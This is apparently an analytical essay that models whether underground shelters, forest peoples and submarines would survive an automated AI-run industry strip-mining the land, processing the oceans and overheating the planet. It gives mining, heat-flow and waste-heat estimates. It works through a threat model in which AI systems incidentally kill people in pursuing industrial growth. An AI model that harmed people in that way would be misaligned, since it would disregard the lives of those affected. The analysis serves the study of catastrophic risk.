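The deepest mine in the world is Mponeng, a gold mine south-west of Johannesburg. Its owner, Harmony, works ore there at depths between 3,160 and 3,740 metres and plans to increase the mine's total depth from 3.9 to 4.22 kilometres, as Frost (2026) reports in *Sequenced approach to achieve renewed gold ounces*. Miners can go so deep partly because the crust there is unusually cool. The rock at the bottom is about 66 °C, which implies that it warms by only about 12 °C per kilometre of depth. Even so, the face where they cut the ore could reach 60 °C without refrigeration, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Mine cooling*.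 To cool the mine, six machines of 3.5 megawatts (MW) each make about 5,000 tonnes of ice a day, which absorbs heat at about 19 MW as it melts.

Human heat tolerance is usually measured by wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool a surface. When it is high, sweat no longer cools the body. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, a 2026 review, gives 35 °C as the theoretical limit for a healthy adult at rest, but people in some chamber tests began to overheat at 30 or 31 °C. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (2023) models six-hour exposures and finds a limit of about 34 °C in very humid air. Mine designers aim for lower temperatures because miners have to work. *Strategy to identify and mitigate hazards in deep-level mine ventilation systems* (Jacobs, van Laar and Schutte, 2022) uses a design value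 of 28.5 °C at the working face.

Breath and sweat soon saturate the air in a sealed shelter, so the air's wet-bulb temperature ends up close to the temperature of the rock. With the gradients above, the wet-bulb temperature in a shelter without cooling would reach 30.5 °C at a depth of 520 to 620 metres and 35 °C at 670 to 800 metres. In a cold climate, these depths would be 300 or 400 metres greater. The command centre in Cheyenne Mountain is therefore about as deep as people could live without cooling.

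Cooling a small shelter takes far less power than cooling a mine. Once the surrounding rock has settled down, heat flows into a round chamber at a rate of

Q = 4πkRΔT,

where k is the conductivity of the rock (about 3 watts per metre per degree), R is the radius of the chamber and ΔT is the difference in temperature between the rock and the air. A chamber with a radius of 20 metres, two kilometres down and held at 25 °C, would take in 30 to 38 kilowatts, and 150 people would add about 15 more. In the first year the rock might give off three times as much. The Toshiba reactor that Jebari has in mind for his permanent shelter would produce 10 MW, so power isn't the obstacle. The difficulty is where to put the heat. The shelter must send it up a shaft, which ties the people to the surface, or push it into rock that is already hot.

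People already work at such depths. SNOLAB, a Canadian physics laboratory, has clean rooms two kilometres down, which staff reach through a working nickel mine. China's Jinping laboratory has 2.4 kilometres of rock above it, but it lies inside a mountain and trucks drive in from the side. SNOLAB would be a poor refuge from an industry that was mining nickel, as would Jinping from one that was removing the mountain.

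Four kilometres is a generous limit for the depth of a refuge, and most would be within a few hundred metres of the surface. Heat would stop people from going deeper well before it stopped mining machines, which don't need cool air.

### If the industry dug up all the land

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. At 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre, the top four kilometres of it weigh 1.6 × 10^21 kilograms. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* puts the world's extraction of materials in 2020 at 100 billion tonnes, or 10^14 kilograms. At that rate, digging up the top four kilometres would take 16 million years.

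Exponential growth shortens this enormously. If the industry digs r kilograms a year at the start and its output doubles every T years, it will have dug a mass M after

t = T × log₂(1 + M ln 2 / (rT))

years. With yearly doubling, the top four kilometres of all land are gone in about 23 years. With a doubling time of 30 years they last about 550.

A doubling time of thirty years is close to the historical record. UNEP finds that material use grows by more than 2.3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 30 years. The International Resource Panel, the group of scientists behind UNEP's report, estimates that material use has risen from 30 to 106 billion tonnes since 1970, which gives the same doubling time. If anything, growth is now slower. Schandl, Marcos‐Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Global material flows and resource productivity*, find a slowdown since about 2014, and UNEP's projection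 of 160 billion tonnes by 2060 implies a doubling time of nearly 60 years. At that rate the excavation would take a thousand years.

The one-year figure is an assumption about a fully automated economy, and it falls within Binder's range for one. At the two ends of that range, the excavation would take 18 and 49 years, not counting a slow start.

An error in the starting rate has little effect on how long the excavation takes. UNEP's total includes crops and timber, which are not mined. *Global surface mining and land reclamation of time series from 1985–2022* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the total without them at about 80 billion tonnes. Starting from that figure, excavation that doubles every year takes four months longer. But miners and builders also move much rock and soil that never becomes a product. The British Geological Survey's *Humans overtake nature as the biggest contributors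 to landscape evolution* (2018) reports an estimate of 316 billion tonnes a year, or about 150 cubic kilometres. Starting from that rate shortens the 23 years by less than two. An error in the doubling time, however, changes the duration almost in proportion.

The same arithmetic makes depth a poor defence. Suppose the industry wants common rock and strips the land evenly from the top.

| Depth dug across all land | Mass of rock (kg) | Time if digging doubles every year | Time if it doubles every 30 years |
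|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4 × 10^18 | 15 years | 300 years |
| 100 m | 4 × 10^19 | 18 years | 400 years |
| 1 km | 4 × 10^20 | 21 years | 500 years |
| 4 km | 1.6 × 10^21 | 23 years | 550 years |

Moving a shelter from 100 metres to four kilometres down means the industry must dig through forty times as much rock to reach it, which takes 5.3 doublings (log₂ 40). If mining doubles every year, the move delays discovery by only a little over five years, and people would have to live in rock above 100 °C. With a 30-year doubling time the delay is 160 years, long enough for much else to change, so the extra depth is worthwhile if growth is slow.

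The amount of ground already mined would also give those inside little warning. If the industry doubles every year, it has dug through about 2 per cent of the four-kilometre layer after 18 years and 9 per cent after 20. It removes half of the layer in the last year, at some eight million times the present annual rate. An industry may never get that far, because the planet has to shed the heat from all this work, and because nobody has shown that an AI would have a use for six hundred million cubic kilometres of rock. The 23 years are best read as how long this kind of growth would take to run out of land if nothing else stopped it.

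### Mines that follow the ore

Existing mines are confined to particular places. Xu and colleagues combined two satellite inventories of surface mines, removed the edges where vegetation had not changed for two decades, and found that the mines covered 82,552 square kilometres, about the size of Austria or 0.055 per cent of the world's land. Maus (2026), in *A data-driven approach to mapping global commodity-specific mining land-use*, added quarries and other sites that volunteers had marked on OpenStreetMap, and found 145,738 square kilometres, or just under 0.1 per cent.

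Starting from Maus's figure, mines would cover half the land after 9 doublings of their area, and starting from the smaller figure, after nearly 10. But mined area has been growing more slowly than tonnage, because mines also get deeper. Xu and colleagues find that about half of the area they mapped became mine between 1985 and 2022. Taken at face value, this means that mined area doubled in about 38 years, while tonnage took 25 to 30. The dating is approximate, and agreed with reference samples 67 per cent of the time. If area and tonnage kept growing at these relative rates, covering half the land would take 11 to 15 doublings of output. An economy that doubled every year would reach that point well before it could dig up everything, though a metal shortage might stop it sooner.

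Both maps include waste heaps, ponds and processing plants as well as excavations. A bunker 300 metres below a waste heap may be intact, though its entrance is not. Underground workings, meanwhile, do not appear in satellite images. The gold-bearing layers at Mponeng are at most a metre or two thick, so miners can remove several square kilometres of them, more than three kilometres down, without coming near a shelter at a depth of 100 metres.

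Counting doublings to half the land also assumes that no two mines overlap. Suppose instead that N mines, each with area a, fall at random on land with total area A. Any one of them misses a given refuge with probability 1 − a/A, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − a/A)^N. When the mines are small and numerous this is very nearly exp(−Na/A). Writing n for N/A, the number of mines per square kilometre, the share of land covered is

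C = 1 − exp(−n × a).

Mines cover half the land when n × a reaches 0.69 and 99 per cent when it reaches 4.6, which takes only 2.7 more doublings. But C, the share of land covered, never reaches 1, because mines scattered at random keep overlapping older ones and always leave some ground uncovered.

A mine can also ruin a shelter outside its boundary. If a round mine has radius r and does damage out to a distance d from its edge, the affected area is π(r + d)² instead of πr². Maus groups pits and other works that belong together, and the 28,453 groups with a known product, such as coal or gold, average 3.8 square kilometres. A circle of that area has a radius of 1.1 kilometres. Damage reaching one kilometre beyond the edge makes the affected area nearly four times as large, and damage reaching five kilometres makes it about thirty times as large.

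| Damage reaches beyond the edge | Land within reach today | Doublings of mined area to half the land, if the industry opens more mines | The same, if it enlarges the mines it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 0.07% | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 1 km | 0.3% | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| 5 km | 2% | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 10 km | 7% | 3.2 | 8.9 |

The last two columns differ because a few large holes have much less edge than many small ones of the same total area. Damage beyond the edge makes mining endanger refuges much sooner if the industry opens thousands of new mines, but makes little difference if it enlarges a few giant ones. The pattern of growth depends partly on the metal, since bauxite and nickel mining spreads sideways, while copper companies tend to expand mines at the big deposits they already have.

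Mining can affect people who live off the land at greater distances than any in the table. Xu and colleagues cite studies of tropical mines that found deforestation up to 70 kilometres away. Much of this probably comes from the roads, farms and towns that grow up around a mine. An industry run by robots would need fewer farms and towns, but it would still need roads and power.

The formula's weakest assumption is that mines are placed at random. Mines cluster around ore, so they overlap more and cover less land than the formula implies. The formula gives a fair first guess only for a refuge whose builders chose the site for reasons unrelated to its geology. If they chose it for hard, dry, stable granite, mining is somewhat less likely to reach the refuge than the formula implies.

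### What a hundred refuges are worth

Suppose that mining destroys any given refuge with a probability of 99 per cent. If there are 100 refuges and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them are lost is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, so at least one survives with a probability of 63 per cent. Islands, bunkers and forest peoples together make up many more than 100 refuges, and with 500 the chance that at least one survives would be over 99 per cent. This is the best argument that incidental destruction would leave someone alive, and it does not depend on the AI having any goodwill.

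Even if each refuge's survival is independent of the others', the 63 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 is left falls to 1 per cent if the mined area doubles once more. In the coverage formula, that doubling squares each refuge's chance of survival, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

The larger assumption is that each refuge's survival is independent of the others'. If an industry has a 99 per cent chance of digging up everything and otherwise never starts, each refuge still faces a 99 per cent risk, but either all of them survive or none do. The chance that at least one survives is then 1 per cent, and building a thousand more would not raise it. Under total excavation, it doesn't matter that a refuge in Patagonia and one in Siberia have different geology, depths and owners, because the survival of both depends only on whether the machines dig up everything.

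When mining follows ore, the risk to each refuge depends on its local geology. Nickel beneath a bunker in Chile doesn't make nickel beneath one in Finland more likely, so the refuges' fates are closer to independent. The risks are also unequal. For any given average risk, this makes it more likely that at least one refuge survives, provided their fates are independent. If 98 of 100 refuges are certain to be destroyed and the other two each have an even chance, the average risk is still 99 per cent, but the probability that at least one survives is 75 per cent. A few shelters in rock without useful ore may therefore be more useful than many in ordinary places.

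Refuges share some risks. If the industry starts mining common rock, all the shelters in barren granite lose their protection at once. Switzerland's 300,000 shelters are also far from independent, because they lie within a few hundred kilometres of one another and mostly under towns. The effective number of refuges is the number of sites that could fail for different reasons, which may be quite small.

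One surviving refuge might not be enough. Jebari's shelter would hold about 150 people, while Vermeer thinks it would take a few thousand to revive the species. If recovery needed, say, ten such shelters, and each of 100 refuges had a 99 per cent risk of being destroyed, the chance that enough would survive would be roughly one in ten million.

### How mining wrecks a shelter it never touches

Most shelters need an air intake, an exit and often a well, all of which begin at the surface. An industry that strips ten metres of soil and rock from the land cuts these off roughly three doublings before it reaches rooms at a depth of 100 metres. Only a refuge as independent of the surface as those Baum and his co-authors describe gets the full benefit of its depth.

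Mining may leave the rock around a nearby shelter intact. The British Geological Survey describes work led by Colin Waters of the University of Leicester on the traces that mines, tunnels and boreholes leave underground. Waters and his colleagues found that the fractures and chemical changes often do not extend far from the works. Damage farther away usually has another cause, such as a collapse, moving water or gas.

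Subsidence is the simplest case. When miners remove a whole panel of coal and let the roof fall in behind them, the ground above sags by up to 90 per cent of the seam's thickness. British mining engineers used to reckon that the sag spreads outwards at 35 degrees from the vertical, so it extends beyond the workings by 0.7 times the depth of the seam. At 600 metres, the depth of the average Chinese coal mine, that is 420 metres. A concrete shelter can sink a metre or two in one piece with little damage. It is more likely to crack near the edge of the sag, where the ground stretches and tilts.

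In block caving, miners cut away the base of an orebody, let it collapse under its own weight and draw off the broken rock from below. The cavity works its way upwards, often as far as the surface, destroying everything in its path. The method is cheap and needs few workers, so it would suit an automated industry mining low-grade copper. At Kiruna in northern Sweden, a related method has deformed so much ground that the mining company LKAB is moving the town centre. The main level of the mine is 1,365 metres down. If rock breaks at 60 degrees from the horizontal, mining at that level disturbs the surface nearly 800 metres beyond the ore. A collapse can also force a deadly blast of air through open tunnels. At Northparkes in Australia in 1999, rock falling into a cavity above a block cave caused a blast that killed four men. A refuge in disused tunnels connected to a new cave would face the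 same danger.

Water carries damage further. A mine below the water table has to pump, and the pumping lowers the water in the surrounding ground. An old rule of thumb among engineers, named after Willy Sichardt, puts the reach of this effect at

R = 3000 × s × √K,

where R is the distance in metres, s is the drop in the water level at the mine in metres, and K is how readily water moves through the ground, in metres per second. For a mine that lowers the water by 300 metres, R is about 9 kilometres in sand (K = 10^−4), 900 metres in fractured rock (10^−6) and 90 metres in tight granite (10^−8). Engineers devised the rule for much shallower excavations, so these are only orders of magnitude. They do suggest which row of the coverage table to use. For a dry bunker in granite, the effect of a mine on groundwater ends well within a kilometre, while a shelter that lives off a well in sand or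 gravel could lose its water to a mine that is out of sight.

In some rocks, draining the water also removes support for the ground above. Around 1960, gold mines near Carletonville, the town closest to Mponeng, began pumping water out of the dolomite above them. Dolomite slowly dissolves in water, which leaves it full of cavities, and soil began to fall into those the pumping had emptied. In December 1962, this caused a sinkhole at the West Driefontein mine that swallowed a crushing plant and 29 people, although the plant stood on undug ground far above the gold.

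Shelters can also flood when pumping stops. A shelter in an old mine may stay dry only because a neighbouring mine is pumping water from the same connected workings. Once mining ends, the industry has no reason to keep pumping, and the shelter floods over months or years unless its own pumps can handle water from the entire system. Flooding can also be sudden, as in 1980, when drillers accidentally drained Lake Peigneur in Louisiana into a salt mine. The risk of flooding is another reason Jebari's suggestion to use old mines as shelters looks poor.

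Gas from mines can enter a shelter through a crack. Coal seams release methane, which can explode, and old workings fill with air that is high in carbon dioxide and low in oxygen. When atmospheric pressure drops, this air seeps out through fractures and forgotten shafts. In Gorebridge, a town near Edinburgh, carbon dioxide from abandoned coal workings entered houses in 2013 and 2014 and made people ill, and the council demolished 64 homes. Working mines use ventilation to clear gas. Jacobs, van Laar and Schutte plan for 15 cubic metres of air a second in each working area, and note that gas from blasting collects only where the air is still. In a shelter that has closed its air intake, the air is still throughout. Its occupants need gas detectors and a way to absorb carbon dioxide, though the absorbers don't remove methane.

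Blasting is less of a threat than it sounds. The shaking falls off quickly with distance, and a common formula for the speed at which the ground moves, in millimetres a second, is

v = 1143 × (D/√W)^−1.6,

where D is the distance in metres and W is the weight of explosive, in kilograms, that goes off at one moment. Houses begin to suffer at about 50 millimetres a second, and loose rock begins to fall in an unlined tunnel at about 300. A charge of one tonne reaches the first value at 220 metres and the second at about 70. Even a charge of 100 tonnes, far larger than mines normally fire at once, would bring down loose rock only within about 700 metres.

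Earthquakes caused by mining can reach further than the digging itself. Deep mining shifts the load on the surrounding rock, which releases some of the strain as tremors. Sensors at the Mponeng mine recorded nearly half a million in a year, most of them minute. Tremors set off directly by blasting and digging cluster within 100 metres of the workings, while larger ones occur on existing faults and may be much further away. In March 2020, a magnitude 2 tremor at Mponeng killed three miners when the rock around them burst. The largest earthquake in South Africa's gold fields, of magnitude 5.5, struck near Orkney in August 2014, killing one person and damaging hundreds of houses. Many seismologists link it to mining.

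A well-built shelter would probably have survived the Orkney earthquake if it was not on the fault. Charles Dowding and Arnon Rozen studied 71 rock tunnels after earthquakes and reported in 1978 that none were damaged where shaking at the surface stayed below about a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. Rock moves as one mass, and a tunnel moves with it. Pipes and shafts are more easily damaged where they cross from soft ground into hard, or pass through a fault that slips. For a refuge meant to stay closed for decades, losing the only borehole to the surface could be as serious as a roof collapse.

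## How energy and waste heat limit the digging

An industry that doubled every year would take about 23 years to dig up the top four kilometres of all land, but that estimate is based only on the mass of rock. Breaking and lifting the rock also takes energy, which the planet must radiate into space as heat. Digging up all the land quickly would therefore heat the planet, and people in a refuge might die of the heat before any machine came near them.

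### The energy needed

The rock in that layer weighs 1.6 × 10^21 kilograms and lies two kilometres down on average. The energy to lift it is mass times gravity times height, or 1.6 × 10^21 × 9.8 × 2,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 joules (J).

Grinding takes more. Mill engineers estimate it with a formula named after Fred Bond,

W = 10w(1/√P − 1/√F),

where W is the energy in kilowatt-hours per tonne, F and P are the sizes of the pieces before and after, in micrometres, and w is the work index, a measure of how hard the rock is to grind. *Trade Off Realities in HPGR vs SAG Milling* (2023) gives a work index of about 18 for the ore at two Australian gold mines, and 911 Metallurgist's *Table of Bond Work Index by Minerals* lists much the same for basalt and andesite, two common volcanic rocks. Reducing metre-sized blocks to grains of 0.2 millimetres then takes 12.5 kilowatt-hours per tonne, or 45 kilojoules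 per kilogram. For the whole layer that is 7 × 10^25 J.

Lifting and grinding together would take about 10^26 J, or roughly 160,000 years of humanity's present energy use. Better machines would not reduce this much. The U.S. Department of Energy (2013) estimated that cutting the energy used in grinding and haulage to its practical minimum would save 37 per cent of the American mining industry's energy. Stopping at ten-centimetre lumps would take only a thirtieth of the grinding energy, but the industry could not extract the metals from lumps that large.

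The rock in this layer is on average 50 to 60 °C warmer than the surface. Granite holds about 800 J per kilogram for each degree, so if all of it cooled to surface temperature, it would release another 7 × 10^25 J. Smelting would add far more heat. A kilogram of average crust contains 80 grams of aluminium, which takes 4.3 megajoules (MJ) of electricity to smelt, about 70 times the energy needed to dig and grind that kilogram. More than half of that electricity turns into heat at once. The figure of 10^26 J is therefore low for any industry that makes something out of what it digs.

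### How hot the surface becomes

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or 3.8 × 10^24 joules a year, and radiates the same amount back into space. Digging up the layer would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in 26 years.

By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If the planet absorbs sunlight S at temperature T₀, then S = bT₀^4, where b is a constant that depends on the planet's size and atmosphere. Add waste heat Q, and the surface has to warm until S + Q = bT^4. Dividing one equation by the other gives

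T = T₀(1 + Q/S)^(1/4),

with T₀ about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use an equivalent formula. When they tried it on a case that others had run through a detailed climate model, it gave 0.36 °C of warming where the model gave 0.44 to 0.54, so it probably errs on the low side. One reason is that it leaves out changes in the atmosphere, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air.

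Balbi and Lingam identify three levels of warming. About 6 °C might be enough to collapse the world's biodiversity. At about 12 °C, heat stress would make large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At about 42 °C, the planet might begin to lose its water to space. The table also includes the warming that would raise the average surface temperature to 100 °C. Its times are for digging and grinding at a constant rate, with no other source of waste heat.

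| Warming | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Time to dig 100 m of all land | Time to dig 4 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | 1% | 50 years | 2,600 years |
| 6 °C | 9% | 6 years | 300 years |
| 12 °C | 18% | 3 years | 150 years |
| 42 °C | 72% | 8 months | 36 years |
| 85 °C | 180% | 3 months | 15 years |

An industry that kept its waste heat to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight would need 2,600 years to dig up the full four kilometres, but only about 50 years to dig up the top hundred metres, where most shelters are.

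Half the digging in the 23-year excavation would happen in the final year, releasing 5 × 10^25 J of heat, or 13 times the energy the Earth absorbs from sunlight in a year. To shed this heat as fast as it was released, the Earth would have to radiate 14 times as much heat as it does now, and by the formula, its surface would be at nearly 290 °C.

A year is too short for the surface to settle at that temperature, because water and rock would absorb much of the heat. The oceans could absorb all of it and warm by only 9 °C if something stirred them to the bottom, but on their own they take about a thousand years to mix, and the digging would release its heat on land. If the heat stayed in the crushed rock instead, the continents would be covered in rubble at well over 100 °C. People on the surface would die before that year. With yearly doubling, the heat from digging alone passes the 12-degree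 level about six years before the last rock comes up, and the 42-degree level about four years before. The oceans might delay the warming by a year or two.

### Published limits on energy use

Several authors have estimated how long energy use can grow before the planet overheats, though none was considering excavation. Balbi and Lingam find that growth of 1 per cent a year would make the Earth uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) assume growth of 15 per cent a year, roughly the recent rate for data centres' power demand, and calculate that the surface would reach 100 °C in 67 years. (Their result is consistent with a starting temperature of −18 °C, which is the Earth's temperature as seen from space. Starting from 15 °C gives 62 years.) In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Naudé (2026) assumes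 that a superintelligence raises economic growth to 35 per cent a year and gets 26 years, or 30 if energy use grows slightly more slowly than the economy, as he also assumes. If energy use doubled every year, it would take just over 13 years.

Waste heat would limit the digging before fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that fusing all the deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, in the oceans would yield 1.6 × 10^31 J, enough to dig up the layer 160,000 times. The researcher Carl Shulman says in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that with too many nuclear power stations, "eventually the oceans would boil".

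These limits apply to an economy's whole energy use, and digging is a small part of that today. *Mining legacy processes setting the industry behind in sustainability targets*, a trade-press article, reports that crushing and grinding take about 1 per cent of the world's energy. Humanity uses about 6 MJ for every kilogram of material it extracts, roughly a hundred times the energy needed to dig and grind a kilogram of rock. If digging took a similarly small share of an AI economy's energy, the economy would reach the heat limit after far less digging than the table above suggests.

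### Ways round the limit

Solar power adds much less heat than fusion does, but it adds some, because dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) calls solar power thermodynamically safe because it only redirects heat that the Sun delivers anyway, which is a slight overstatement. Perfectly black panels over the entire planet would warm it by 27 °C, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula. Panels that covered all the land and reflected 5 per cent of the light would warm the planet by about 7 °C, and in practice by less, because clouds reflect much of the light that Earth sends back to space.

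But sunlight also limits the pace. The solar panels that Binder designed to cover all land would supply 6 petawatts. If all of that power went into digging, it would take ten years to remove the top 100 metres and more than 500 years to remove four kilometres, and the machines would have to keep moving the panels out of their way. Digging faster would require fusion or power sent down from space, and both add heat to the surface.

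*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests that an industry could get rid of its waste heat with radiators in space. These would work well for heat produced in space, but heat from a mine would first have to be carried to orbit. A kilogram of molten lava carries about 1.5 MJ of heat and needs more than 30 MJ to reach orbit, so a launcher that wasted a tenth of its energy on the ground would leave more heat behind than it removed. Very tall towers that pumped hot fluid up and brought it back cold would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to build them on the scale required.

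Balbi and Lingam also mention shading the Earth. A sunshade can offset at most as much heat as the planet now absorbs from sunlight. A complete sunshade would leave the surface dark for any survivors who came out of their shelters, but an industry could then release 1.2 × 10^17 watts without raising the average surface temperature, and dig up the layer in 26 years.

The remaining option is to move industry off the planet, which Shulman expects a rich society to do with its computing. Nachtrieb and Smith note that companies including SpaceX already plan to put data centres in orbit. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) adds that an industry's energy use may grow much more slowly than its territory, in which case it could spread through the solar system without coming near these limits. Moving industry off the planet might spare people in refuges if the mining moved too. But if the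 mining stayed, moving computers to orbit might allow more excavators to run, because the Earth would have less heat to shed from computing.

### A shelter under hot ground

Rock is a good insulator. The property that sets how fast heat spreads through it is its thermal diffusivity, as Jessop, Judge and Drury (1981), in *Existing Data on Specific Heat and Thermal Diffusivity of Rocks and Minerals*, explain. For most rock it is about 10^−6 square metres per second. Heat crosses a thickness L in a time of roughly

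t = L²/10^−6 seconds,

which is 3 years for 10 metres, 300 years for 100 metres and 30,000 years for a kilometre. By then about half of the warming at the surface has arrived. After a tenth of that time, less than 3 per cent has.

If the surface jumped to 100 °C and stayed there, the rock around a shelter 100 metres down would take about a century to reach 35 °C, the theoretical limit for survival in damp air. The ground around a shelter a few metres under a Swiss apartment block would reach that temperature in a month or two. Extra depth protects far more against heat than against excavation, because heat takes a hundred times as long to reach ten times the depth.

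The same insulation traps people's body heat. The 15 kilowatts from the people in Jebari's shelter would eventually warm the walls of a chamber 20 metres in radius by 20 °C, although it would take many decades to get close. Growing food underground would produce far more heat. If the plants turned 2 per cent of the electricity for their lamps into food, feeding 150 people would take 750 kilowatts. The rock could carry that much heat away only if the walls were about 1,000 °C hotter than their surroundings.

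A shelter that grows its own food must therefore send its heat to the surface, which is possible even when the surface is hot. Pumping heat from a room at 25 °C into surroundings at 100 °C takes at least a quarter as much energy as the heat moved, and a working reactor could supply several times that. The pipes to the surface can also bring in outside air, which the occupants can cool before they breathe it. A deep well can supply water that warms only as slowly as the rock around it, provided rain still refills the ground. A shelter with a reactor might survive for a long time under a surface that would kill anyone outdoors, but only as long as the digging left its pipes intact.

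### Whether heat or digging comes first

The order depends mainly on how much energy the economy uses per kilogram dug and how fast it grows. If digging grows exponentially, the total dug so far is the current yearly rate times T/ln 2, where T is the doubling time in years. A slower-growing industry has therefore dug more by the time it reaches a given level of heat. The next table assumes that the digging is spread evenly over all land and that none of the energy comes from sunlight on Earth.

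| Energy use and doubling time | Depth dug at 12 °C of warming | Depth dug at 42 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Digging and grinding only, doubling every year | 50 m | 200 m |
| Digging and grinding only, doubling every 30 years | 1.4 km | over 4 km |
| Whole economy with today's balance, doubling every year | 0.4 m | 1.6 m |
| Whole economy with today's balance, doubling every 30 years | 12 m | 50 m |

With yearly doubling, the delay from the oceans might let the machines get about three times as deep as this.

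Waste heat would become deadly long before digging reached the refuges if the economy resembled today's, grew quickly and ran on fusion. People outdoors would be dying when the industry had dug an average of less than two metres, although it would have dug far deeper where it had found ore. Digging would reach shelters near the surface before the heat became deadly if the machines spent most of their energy on digging. Digging would also come first if the industry ran on sunlight or the AI limited its heat. If waste heat equalled 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight and all of it came from digging, the machines would take about 300 years to reach 600 metres, which is about as deep as people can live without cooling.

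An AI might well have a reason to limit its waste heat, because power stations, solar panels and computers work less well in hot surroundings. But machines tolerate much more heat than people do, so a limit that suited the machines could still allow enough heat to kill everyone on the surface.

Heat also weakens the case for having many refuges, because they all share one atmosphere. A cold site helps for a while, since parts of inland Antarctica would still be below freezing after 42 °C of warming. But with yearly doubling, the average surface would go from 12 °C of warming to the boiling point of water in less than four years.

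## Ocean processing and refuges at sea

A nuclear submarine can release its waste heat into the cold water around it, whereas rock traps the heat of a bunker. Turchin and Green's *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* lists this cooling among the advantages of nuclear submarines as refuges. A submarine can also move away from danger, and no excavator would dig it up. But an AI industry might use the ocean in several ways, some more dangerous than others to people at sea.

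### What seawater offers

The table shows how much seawater would hold a year's world supply of each substance. For comparison, the world's desalination plants make about 40 cubic kilometres (4 × 10^10 cubic metres) of fresh water a year.

| Substance | In a cubic metre | Seawater holding a year's supply | Extraction by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 110 kg | 0.9 km³ | Electrolysis on a small scale, mostly of fresh water |
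| Magnesium | 1.3 kg | 0.8 km³ | Commercial since 1941, though most of the metal now comes from rock |
| Deuterium | 33 g | 0.05 km³, if it met all human energy use | Factories make heavy water for reactors, but no fusion plant sells power |
| Lithium | 0.18 g | over 1,000 km³ | Laboratory and pilot work |
| Uranium | 0.0033 g | about 20,000 km³ | Trials only |

Fusing the deuterium in one cubic metre of seawater would yield about 12 terajoules, as much as burning nearly 2,000 barrels of oil. A fusion industry would therefore need very little of the ocean. Even an industry large enough to warm the planet by 12 °C with its waste heat would process less than 60 cubic kilometres of seawater a year. At that rate, it would take 23 million years to process the whole ocean.

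Lithium and uranium require far more water, but lifting a kilogram of water by ten metres takes only about 100 joules, a thousandth of the energy needed to dig and grind a kilogram of rock. Seawater has less than a hundredth as much lithium as average crust, so pumping it would take about a ninth as much energy per kilogram of lithium as mining common rock. Ordinary lithium ores would take much less energy than either. Uranium may not require pumping. Around 2000, Japanese researchers collected about a kilogram of uranium by hanging plastic fabric in a sea current.

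Cooling would use the most water. A cubic metre of seawater absorbs about 41 megajoules when it warms by 10 °C. If seawater carried off all the waste heat of an industry at the 12-degree level, the plants would draw in 1.7 × 10^16 cubic metres a year, or 1.3 per cent of the ocean. That is about 300,000 times as much water as the industry would need for its deuterium.

### Passing water through a plant

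The ocean holds about 1.3 × 10^18 cubic metres of water. Today's desalination plants would have to double their yearly output 25 times to process that much in a year. If their output doubled every year, they would process a total volume of water equal to the ocean's in just over 24 years. Digging up the top four kilometres of all land would take almost the same time if the amount dug each year also doubled annually.

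They would not have treated all of the water, however. Let v be the number of ocean volumes processed and U the share of the water that has never entered a plant. If the plants return the water and it mixes evenly, each further bit of processing reduces U in proportion to what is left, so

U = exp(−v).

If the ocean mixed perfectly, 37 per cent of its water would still be untreated after industrial plants had processed a volume equal to the whole ocean. That share would fall to 5 per cent after three ocean volumes and 1 per cent after 4.6. The real ocean mixes slowly, so plants on the coast would treat the same inshore water repeatedly. The cooling flow at the 12-degree level would pass the water above the continental shelves through plants roughly eight times a year. Islanders who live by fishing could lose their food even if the open ocean had hardly changed.

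The formula describes things that drift, such as plankton and fish eggs. A submarine can steer, and suction fades quickly with distance. If an intake draws in Q cubic metres a second from all sides, the water at a distance of r metres moves towards it at

s = Q/(4πr²)

metres a second. An intake of a million cubic metres a second, nearly the flow of all the world's rivers, would pull water faster than one metre a second only within about 280 metres. Missile submarines can travel at more than ten metres a second. Some 40,000 such plants could process a whole ocean volume every year, yet the zones of fast water around them would fill only three millionths of the sea.

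The plants' pipes might be a greater danger than their suction. If each plant hung a single pipe into deep water, there would be one pipe for every 9,000 square kilometres. A submarine 13 metres wide, cruising blindly at five knots, would sweep about 1,000 square kilometres in a year and have about one chance in nine of hitting a pipe. The risk would be much smaller if the crew listened for pipes or kept the vessel still. A seabed habitat near an outfall could not avoid any hot water the plant discharged.

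### Taking the water away

Boiling water away takes far more energy than pumping it. The ocean weighs about 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms and averages about 4 °C. Each kilogram takes about 0.4 megajoules to heat to 100 °C and another 2.26 megajoules to turn into steam.

| Treatment of the whole ocean | Energy (J) | Sunlight the Earth absorbs in |
|---|---|---|
| Lift it 10 metres and return it | 1.3 × 10^23 | 12 days |
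| Desalinate it, at 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| Heat it to 100 °C | 5 × 10^26 | 140 years |
| Heat it and evaporate it | 3.7 × 10^27 | 970 years |
| Split it into hydrogen and oxygen | 2 × 10^28 | over 5,000 years |

Evaporation alone would not keep the water out of the sea, because vapour normally falls as rain within a couple of weeks. To remove the water permanently, an industry would have to split it into hydrogen and oxygen, store it on land or launch it into space.

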